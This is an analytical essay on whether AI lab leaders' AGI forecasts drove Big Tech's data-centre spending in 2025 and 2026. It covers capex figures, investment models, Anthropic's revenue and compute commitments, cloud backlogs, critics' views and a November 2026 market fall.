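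In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei estimated that a gigawatt of computing costs about $10 billion to $15 billion a year (Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*). At that price, 100 gigawatts would cost $1 trillion to $1.5 trillion a year, and 250 gigawatts up to $3.75 trillion. Patel puts the world's wages at about $50 trillion a year, so covering these costs would take revenue equal to 2 or 3 percent of wages for 100 gigawatts and as much as 7.5 percent for 250. AI that falls well short of AGI might earn the smaller amount. The larger amount is much harder to imagine without something close to AGI, but companies had only talked about building 250 gigawatts and had not spent the money.

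Cahn also thought Microsoft and Amazon were concentrating on getting customers to use existing models, while Oracle, Meta and the computing-rental company CoreWeave were betting on AGI. A few months later Amazon announced the largest capex plan of all.

His evidence that forecasts had lengthened is mixed. He cites three people:

- Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs another lab, had said that pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text, was finished as a source of progress. That is a claim about method and contains no date.
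- Andrej Karpathy, another early OpenAI researcher, had predicted "a decade of agents" in place of AGI in 2027. This is a real lengthening.
- Altman had published "The Gentle Singularity" in June 2025. Cahn reads the title as a retreat, but Altman wrote in the essay that "the takeoff has started" and that 2026 would probably bring systems able to find new insights. "Gentle" described how the change would feel to people living through it.

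Cahn had a better case by December. His *AI in 2026* cites Patel's interviews with Sutskever, Karpathy and the machine-learning pioneer Richard Sutton, and describes a new consensus that AGI would come in the 2030s at the earliest. Sutskever had given Patel a range of five to twenty years. Cahn predicted delays in both AGI and data centres, which take about two years to build and depend on suppliers that had expanded slowly. TSMC, which makes most advanced AI chips, had raised its revenue by 50 percent since 2022 but its capex by only 10 percent. Cahn also reported that Big Tech's demand for capex was "stronger than ever", and expected the use of AI to keep rising fast.

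The leaders of the three labs did not join this consensus. In January 2025, Hassabis said AGI was three to five years away. He said five to ten years in March and just after 2030 in May, and in January 2026 he gave it a 50 percent chance of arriving by the end of the decade. His estimates stayed around 2030 with little trend, while Alphabet's capital spending rose from $92 billion to a planned $180 billion. A fixed date does get closer each year, which makes investment more attractive. But for an investor who wants a 20 percent annual return, a payoff four years away is worth only 20 percent more than the same payoff five years away, which is too little to account for a near doubling of capital spending.

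Amodei's dates also moved little. In October 2024 he wrote that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer. In February 2026 he recalled this as a hunch of "2026, maybe 2027", which is firmer than what he wrote. He said he wouldn't be surprised to be off by a year or two. His new hunch, held at about 50/50, was that it would take one to two more years, perhaps one to three, which means early 2027 to early 2029.

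Spending clearly did not depend on well-known researchers agreeing that AGI was close. But the people whose forecasts lengthened were mostly not the ones negotiating with Nvidia, Oracle and SoftBank, so the rise in spending is consistent with investors trusting Altman and ignoring Karpathy. This makes the year a weaker test of the labs' influence than it first appears.

### How much progress the spending assumes

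Cahn never quantifies the probability implied by spending. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, estimates something similar, namely how much productivity must rise for the five largest spenders to break even on their 2024 to 2027 investment.

In their model, a company's ideal stock of equipment grows in proportion to its productivity. A sudden jump in productivity therefore leaves companies with too little equipment, and they invest to catch up. They must also replace equipment as it wears out, at an assumed rate of a quarter each year. This gives

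productivity factor = (I ÷ K + 1 − δ) ÷ (1 + 3δ),

where I is total investment over the four years, K the stock of equipment beforehand and δ the rate at which it wears out. The companies' capex of $155 billion in 2022 implies an initial stock of 155 ÷ 0.25, or $620 billion. Investment from 2024 to 2027 comes to $2,452 billion, and the formula gives a factor of about 2.7.

That factor applies only to the AI sector, which produced roughly 3 percent of output before the jump. With no further breakthroughs, it adds about 5 percentage points to GDP by 2030. The factor also depends on an estimate of $1,090 billion for 2027, a year for which none of the companies had issued formal guidance. If the calculation stops at 2026 and the formula is adjusted for three years, the factor falls to about 2.0.

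Wachter and Wachter also measure Amodei's forecast on the same scale. They interpret his "country of geniuses" as 300 million additional workers, each producing $175,000 a year. The AI sector would have to grow about 22-fold from its 2027 level, which would take roughly three more 2.7-fold jumps after the first. The companies' spending through 2027 therefore assumes a large improvement in AI, but far less than Amodei was predicting. This counts against Cahn's view that only AGI can explain the buildout, at least for the part companies had budgeted.

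The calculation assumes that managers invest sensibly. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that managers could be caught up in a bubble, or that each company could be building for a market share that they can't all have. When they repeat the calculation for each company, the factor ranges from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle. Oracle started with a small business and had large orders from OpenAI, so its figure may mostly reflect OpenAI's optimism.

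Bond prices are further evidence of what investors believed. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examined US government bond yields around 30 major model releases by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell around the releases, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which the median forecast date for AGI on the prediction site Metaculus moved earlier.

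The fall in yields is puzzling because people who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, so faster expected growth should push interest rates up. Under a standard model, falling yields imply a drop in expected growth, or a lower chance of an extreme outcome such as human extinction or an end to scarcity. Andrews and Farboodi offer other explanations. The gains from AI might go to wealthy people who save a lot and buy safe bonds, or AI might improve the government's finances and make its debt safer. They cannot tell which is right, but they conclude that investors take the possibility of transformative AI seriously.

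This result is more consistent with investors learning from new models than from chief executives' essays. It isn't conclusive, because labs also promote their forecasts when they release models, and yields began to move before the release dates. Neither paper can show where investors got their beliefs. Capex and bond yields would look the same whether investors were persuaded by Altman, a rival's product or using ChatGPT at work.

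### Why Amodei did not buy more

Amodei's interview with Patel is the most detailed public account of how a lab leader uses a forecast to order computing. Anthropic's revenue had grown from nothing to $100 million in 2023, then about tenfold a year, to $1 billion in 2024 and between $9 billion and $10 billion in 2025. Data centres take a year or two to build or reserve, so early in 2026 Amodei had to decide how much computing he would want at the end of 2027.

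If Anthropic's revenue kept growing tenfold a year from an annualised $10 billion, it would reach $100 billion by late 2026 and $1 trillion by late 2027. Anthropic could then pay $1 trillion a year for computing, or $5 trillion over a five-year contract. Amodei said he could not place that order, because Anthropic would go bankrupt even if its revenue reached $800 billion. The growth rates and shortfalls below follow from his figures.

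| What happens | Annualised revenue at the end of 2027 | Yearly shortfall on a $1 trillion order |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold growth each year | $1 trillion | None |
| About ninefold growth each year | $800 billion | $200 billion |
| Fivefold growth each year | $250 billion | $750 billion |
| Tenfold growth, but a year late | $100 billion | $900 billion |

Amodei said Anthropic could multiply its revenue by 80 in two years and still fail, so he was supporting "hundreds of billions, not trillions". He said this was enough for a very good outcome but not for another two years of tenfold growth. He accused unnamed rivals of not having "written down the spreadsheet".

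Patel thought this caution was inconsistent with the forecast. He argued that someone who really expected a country of geniuses within one to three years should want the largest data centre available. If drug companies and banks were slow to hire the geniuses, he said, the geniuses could start their own companies or work on better AI. Patel said that even on the slowest version of Amodei's timeline, Anthropic should want $10 trillion of computing by 2029.

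Amodei replied that he was much surer about the technology than about the revenue. Trillions in sales might come one or two years after the geniuses, or possibly as many as five, because businesses take time to adopt new tools and medicines take time to test. He also thought that $1 trillion of computing a year would bring only limited gains over $300 billion, since each extra dollar spent on training improves a model by less. And $10 trillion of computing was not available to buy. He argued that the industry as a whole was already building at the pace Patel had in mind: 10 to 15 gigawatts in 2026, tripling each year to around 300 in 2029. At his price per gigawatt, 300 gigawatts would cost $3 trillion to $4.5 trillion a year.

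Patel objected that Amodei's purchases would suit someone who thought trillions in revenue were ten years away. Amodei disagreed, saying it was hard to see how the industry could fail to reach trillions before 2030.

Amodei's position is coherent if being wrong would mean losing the whole company. Let p be the chance that revenue arrives on time, G the extra gain from ordering the larger amount and V the value of the company. The larger order makes sense only if p × G is greater than (1 − p) × V. At even odds, the extra gain has to be worth more than Anthropic. Meta can lose $200 billion and survive, so in the earlier illustration a 9 percent chance of early AGI was enough to justify building. Zuckerberg can therefore spend freely on the same forecast that would lead Amodei to hold back.

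Patel's objection still matters to investors, because they are repaid from revenue and Amodei would not stake the company on a date for that. His short forecast probably raised Anthropic's orders, since a company with $10 billion in revenue was preparing to support hundreds of billions. But he said he looks at the revenue curve when buying data centres, and three years of tenfold growth could have led a chief executive with no opinion about AGI to order a great deal of computing too. He was also speaking as the head of a company that needed investors to think it prudent. Anthropic did commit to far more computing later in 2026, after its revenue had risen several times over.

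### Amazon's conditional $35 billion

For a few days in February 2026, there seemed to be a more direct link than any of this, a contract that would release money when AGI arrived. Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (2026) cited a report by The Information that Amazon would invest $15 billion in OpenAI at once and another $35 billion if OpenAI reached an AGI milestone or pursued a stock listing. The companies were still negotiating.

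Amazon and OpenAI signed two days later. Amazon's *Form 8-K* (2026), its disclosure to the US securities regulator, confirms the listing condition but not the AGI one. Amazon had to buy the remaining shares once OpenAI listed in the United States or met "specified milestones", whichever came first, and could choose to buy them earlier. Amazon redacted the definition of the milestones. Altman told CNBC that "we're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached", as GeekWire reported. OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft has an AGI clause of that kind. Altman's answer does not settle whether AGI could trigger a payment.

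Even a confirmed AGI trigger would be poor evidence that forecasts raise money. It would have tied Amazon's payment to AGI being achieved, and an investor who doubted Altman's timeline would have good reason to ask for that condition.

The commercial terms give a plainer motive. OpenAI agreed to spend another $100 billion with Amazon's cloud business over eight years and to use 2 gigawatts of Amazon's own chips. Jassy said Amazon had already included the partnership in its projections when it announced $200 billion of capex, so part of the demand behind that figure came from OpenAI, which Amazon was about to finance. Amazon had paid the full $50 billion by the end of July 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI*. OpenAI had not listed its shares, and Amazon did not explain why it had paid.

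## March to December 2026: revenue, results and a market fall

By autumn 2026, some of the dates Altman and Amodei had named were close enough to check. Anthropic's accounts were also public for the first time, so outsiders could compare the lab's predictions with what it had earned and agreed to spend.

### Forecasts that have come due

In January 2025 Altman thought the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year. He seems to have been early, judging by OpenAI's own figures. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that OpenAI's agents, given research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, completed 23 percent of them unaided in March 2026 and 46 percent by October. They succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to serve models. However, agents can be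 useful without matching an employee, and Altman's forecast is hard to prove wrong because he said only "might".

In June 2025 he also predicted that 2026 would probably bring systems able to find new insights. That came true in October 2026, when OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI published a computer-checked version of the proof.

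The public models of late 2026 fall short of the "powerful AI" described in Amodei's 2024 essay. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of its employees on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent when graded by hand, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent. The models relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. The labs have stronger unreleased models, and Amodei gave 2026 only as the earliest possible date, so he was not strictly wrong.

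METR estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic* (November 2026) that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate. METR also concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. This is some evidence against the idea that the labs exaggerate progress whenever they can, although a company has less reason to exaggerate in a risk report than when addressing investors.

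The leaders' forecasts for AGI stayed within a few years. Hassabis gave even odds by the end of the decade, and in February 2026 Amodei said one to three years. In September OpenAI said it was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028, a narrower target than AGI. On 10 November Anthropic disclosed that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based more on "what we expect from future models" than on current ones. Progress was fast, as the leaders had forecast, but public models could not yet do what Amodei's earliest date and Altman's talk of agents in the workforce had implied.

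### Anthropic's revenue and its contracts

Anthropic's revenue rose from about $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $11.6 billion in the second, according to figures from Kahn and from Forlini (2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). It reached $16.96 billion in the third (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). Quarterly growth therefore slowed from almost 150 percent to about 47 percent, while the cost of computing and infrastructure rose 77 percent, to $9.86 billion.

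Press reports gave very different totals for the company's spending commitments. The October prospectus left the totals in its table of commitments blank, as Zinner notes, so reporters had to add up the contracts themselves, and they included different ones.

| Total | Source | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| At least $475 billion | Kahn | Cloud purchases |
| $542 billion to $567 billion | Forlini | $417 billion of commitments, plus $125 billion to $150 billion of capacity starting in 2028 to 2031 |
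| Up to $750 billion | Kahn | Cloud purchases and leased chips |
| About $800 billion | Mowshowitz | All compute commitments |
| $895.4 billion | 2 November filing | Anthropic's own table |
| $900.9 billion | 10 November filing | Anthropic's own table |

Leases explain most of the gap. Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026) reports that by the end of June Anthropic had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started. Adding these leases to Kahn's $475 billion gives $796 billion, close to Mowshowitz's figure. Anthropic's table leaves out the later capacity on Google's own AI chips that Forlini counts. Including it would raise the 2 November total above $1 trillion.

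The binding part is much smaller. Even if it uses none of the capacity, Anthropic must pay Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon $110.0 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion, which Sean adds up to $276.2 billion. Zinner reports that Anthropic also agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion with Elon Musk's SpaceX, but that either side can cancel those contracts on 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in early 2027.

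Anthropic signed most of these commitments after its revenue began to rise sharply. It reached its main agreement with Google in March 2026 and with Amazon in April, and signed its SpaceX deals between May and October. In mid-December 2025, its most optimistic plan was to pay Amazon, Google and Microsoft about $200 billion through 2029, according to a report in The Information quoted by Parekh (2026). By November 2026, it expected to incur $451.6 billion with all its suppliers before the end of 2030, EconoTimes reports. The two figures cover different suppliers and periods, but that can't explain the whole increase. Amodei's timeline had hardly moved since 2024, while customers were paying Anthropic many times more and investors had given it far more cash.

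The suppliers also made further funding conditional on results. Google agreed to provide up to $20 billion more, on conditions that include revenue targets. Amazon's additional $15 billion becomes available as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity. These investors may believe Amodei, but Zinner describes no condition that depends on AGI or on any forecast of it.

Demand doesn't fully explain Anthropic's payment commitments. After the $70.7 billion due in the first year, its schedule leaves about $381 billion over the next three and a quarter years, or $117 billion a year, while its third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year. Anthropic therefore needs much more revenue than it has, yet Kahn reports that it warns in its prospectus that "we expect our revenue growth rate to decline over time". It also raised its minimum payment to Google by almost $7 billion between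 the October and November filings, just after its growth had slowed. At the DealBook Summit in December 2025, Amodei said the company plans around a poor scenario, near the 10th percentile of expected growth. If it still does, even its pessimistic forecast puts revenue well above today's level.

### From a lab's order to a hyperscaler's budget

A cloud company's backlog is the revenue that customers have agreed to pay but the company has not yet earned. Hyperscalers use it to plan and justify their capex, according to Advisor Perspectives (2026). In February 2026 the combined backlog of Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Oracle exceeded $1.6 trillion, up 146 percent in a year. By spring it was $2.09 trillion, according to Evans of the trade publication Cloud Wars. The Information estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic accounted for about half.

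| | Backlog in spring 2026 | Share owed by the labs |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | $638 billion | About 47 percent, all OpenAI |
| Microsoft | $627 billion | About 45 percent, all OpenAI |
| Google Cloud | $462 billion | More than 40 percent, Anthropic |
| Amazon Web Services | $364 billion | About half, both labs |

The Oracle share comes from dividing OpenAI's roughly $300 billion contract by Oracle's backlog, and Microsoft disclosed its share earlier in the year. Amazon's share includes an agreement with Anthropic signed just after the quarter ended. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), a wider count in November, found $730.4 billion of signed computing contracts for OpenAI and $671.5 billion for Anthropic. No other buyer had more than $71 billion.

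MZ (2026), a newsletter writer who spent nine years signing large cloud contracts at Microsoft, thought it implausible that two labs could drive the growth of such a large business. That doubt is reasonable for current sales. OpenAI projected about $45 billion of spending on servers in 2026, and Anthropic spent about $19 billion on computing and infrastructure in nine months. Even with a large fourth quarter, the two labs would pay for only about a tenth of what the four biggest hyperscalers planned to invest.

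Future sales depend on the labs far more. By July Microsoft's backlog had grown by about $310 billion in a year, to $678 billion, and Tunguz attributes about $220 billion of the increase to OpenAI. Backlog grew about 84 percent with OpenAI and 25 percent without it. A hyperscaler can therefore build capacity based on a lab's expectations without sharing them, as long as it has a signed contract and some confidence that the lab will pay.

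Stargate now consists largely of such contracts, including the one under which OpenAI owes Oracle $300 billion. OpenAI publishes no accounts, so outsiders can count its signed deals more easily than its running data centres. Epoch AI's September ranking of operating AI data centres put SpaceX's Colossus 2 first, with an estimated 946 megawatts for computing equipment, so no single Stargate site had reached a gigawatt by that measure. Nvidia says OpenAI has committed to deploying about 12 gigawatts of Nvidia systems through 2030.

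### Third-quarter spending and the Google comparison

Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft spent more than $210 billion on capex in the third quarter of 2026, up 84 percent from a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Together they expected to spend $720 billion to $740 billion over the year. The final column below compares the midpoint of each company's guidance with its 2025 total. Microsoft's quarterly figure is the group total minus the other three companies' spending.

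| | Third-quarter capex | Change from a year earlier | 2026 guidance | Change from 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | +118% | $220 billion | +63% |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | +114% | $195–205 billion | +117% |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | +80% | $135–145 billion | +94% |
| Microsoft | About $45 billion | About +30% | $170 billion | +44% |

The four companies' free cash flow for the previous twelve months fell 70 percent, from $209.1 billion to $62.4 billion. Quarterly free cash flow was negative at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. Microsoft lowered its guidance by $5 billion, but only because capacity it was renting from other companies arrived late.

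Executives pointed to customers to explain the spending. Andy Jassy of Amazon called AI "a once in a lifetime opportunity", and Amazon said its cloud business could grow more than 40 percent in both 2027 and 2028 and reach $1 trillion in annual revenue within five to ten years. Meta admitted that its Muse models were very expensive to run but expected to make them more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports that Microsoft's Satya Nadella pointed to growing use of agents, for which customers pay according to how much they use. Microsoft's Azure cloud business grew 48 percent.

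Fitzgerald counted no mentions of "superintelligence" on Amazon's or Alphabet's call. This is weak evidence about what the executives believe, since they could have discussed AGI in other words or in private. But it does show that neither company needed the word to justify record spending to its shareholders. Both companies relied on long-range forecasts of revenue.

Alphabet's capex is growing faster than the others' over the full year, although Hassabis gives later AGI dates than Amodei. This is the opposite of what would be expected if the earliest forecasts determined spending. Amodei's expectations may be adding more to Google's budget than Hassabis's are, because Anthropic accounts for so much of Google's cloud backlog. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reports that Alphabet also announced plans to raise $80 billion for its own AI buildout. It therefore no longer relies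 only on its own cash.

Microsoft is the more informative case because it depends heavily on OpenAI for future sales, yet increased its capex least. Tunguz suggests that this dependence gave Microsoft a reason to hold back, because OpenAI pays for its commitments with money it raises, not profits. About two-thirds of Microsoft's capex goes on processors, and its finance chief, Amy Hood, said the company could slow these purchases if demand changed.

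### The critics after a year of revenue

David Cahn's estimate of the revenue AI must earn kept rising. In *AI's $1.5T Question* (2026), published in July, he uses the same method as in 2024 and puts it at $1.5 trillion. He clarifies that this is the revenue needed over the lifetime of one year's capex. For everything built since ChatGPT's launch, the requirement is roughly $3 trillion. Nvidia's revenue has grown since July, and applying Cahn's formula to the $115.8 billion it reported in November for a single quarter gives as much as $1.85 trillion.

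Sales have grown even faster. If equipment lasts five years, Cahn's $1.5 trillion comes to $300 billion a year. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year. Cape Fear Advisors' *Adding It Up* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI told investors its annualised revenue was approaching $50 billion. The two labs' combined revenue is about 39 percent of the yearly requirement. In June 2024, OpenAI's revenue of $3.4 billion was about 3 percent of the $120 billion a year needed. The full $3 trillion comes to $600 billion a year, and the labs' revenue is about 20 percent of that.

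Cahn says "we should all stand in awe" of Anthropic's growth. In 2025 he argued that only AGI could justify the investments companies were proposing, but he attributes the acceleration in 2026 capex to models that can work on long tasks. This concedes much to the view that progress causes the spending, though most of the revenue he asks for has yet to appear.

Ed Zitron, a technology writer and one of the industry's harshest critics, called his August essay *The AI Demand Bubble* (2026). The best evidence for a demand bubble is the number of suppliers that finance their own customers. Orders funded this way are a poor measure of what anyone will pay for AI. Forlini lists up to $42 billion in potential financing for Anthropic from the chip company Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon. Nvidia expects labs that it backs financially to provide about a quarter of its business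 next year.

But Anthropic's sales come largely from businesses that pay by usage, and according to Mowshowitz it had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. Supplier financing cannot explain what those customers pay, though it could still be inflating orders for later years, which make up most of the commitments.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, warned in August 2023 that generative AI might turn out to be a dud. He doubted that it could earn a trillion dollars a year unless developers fixed its tendency to produce false information. He underestimated how much customers would pay for imperfect models, but the two leading labs are earning only about an eighth of that trillion, and Epoch AI's tests suggest that unreliable work is still a problem. By 13 November 2026 Marcus was writing of a "great Generative AI unraveling".

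### The November fall

AI shares had begun to weaken in October. The Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology companies, hit a record on 6 October. Two days later the Financial Times report put OpenAI's revenue near $50 billion, while investors had expected about $70 billion. The gap came from how investors had adjusted for sales through cloud partners. CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, fell 8 percent that day and Oracle fell 6 percent, though no lab had changed its AGI forecast.

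The large falls followed the US midterm elections on 3 November. *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that voters backed candidates and ballot measures that sought to restrict data centres, and that the Nasdaq was down 5.2 percent in midday trading on 5 November. Analysts at UBS estimated that construction pauses could threaten about 30 percent of the US capacity expected in 2028. Dan Ives, a usually bullish analyst, had forecast that capex growth would peak in 2028 or 2029. He now forecast a peak in 2027, though he still expected spending of more than $1 trillion that year.

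Financing made the fall worse, particularly for smaller companies. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) reports that CoreWeave fell 12 percent on 5 November, while Amazon fell 2.5 percent and Alphabet 2 percent, and that the cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt reached a record. Higher interest rates can cut the value of AI companies even if nobody changes a forecast. If investors demand a return of 22 percent instead of 20, a dollar of profit three years away loses about 5 percent of its present value, and a dollar ten years away loses about 15 percent.

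Two weeks later the Nasdaq fell 10 percent in a week, its steepest weekly drop since 2020. *The AI crash is what the revolution needs* (Croucher, 2026) describes several causes. The Federal Reserve was still raising interest rates, and ten-year government bonds yielded close to 5 percent. Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive over a personal scandal, and the company's shares fell 23 percent that week, even though it reported that revenue had more than doubled. The board reinstated him the following Monday.

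Anthropic went public the same week, in the largest initial public offering on record. It had proposed selling 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise up to $64.35 billion, alongside a separate $26 billion placement. Investors were willing to buy into a lab even while they were selling AI shares generally, though the listing also made them reconsider what other AI companies were worth.

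None of these accounts attributes the fall to a longer AGI forecast. Altman's warning to the market on 16 November was about chip orders. He said many chipmakers were "assuming that we're going to buy all of their chips", when OpenAI had limited demand and limited data centres to put them in. Duprey (2026), in *Sam Altman Just Delivered a Warning to Investors*, reports that Altman still expected demand for computing to grow over the long term and was worried about timing. The warning may have served OpenAI's interests as a large buyer of chips, but it was an odd thing to say for anyone whose overriding aim was to keep suppliers investing.

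The effect on capex is not yet visible. In late October, before the elections, the hyperscalers said they would spend more in 2027, with Alphabet expecting a significant increase and Amazon "meaningfully more". Since the elections, Meta's president, Dina Powell McCormick, has said that building in the United States is "going to be harder" and that every hyperscaler is considering sites abroad, while Nvidia has promised to be "disciplined and selective" in financing its customers. These companies are responding to permits and financing costs, either of which could slow construction even if no lab leader changed their AGI forecast.
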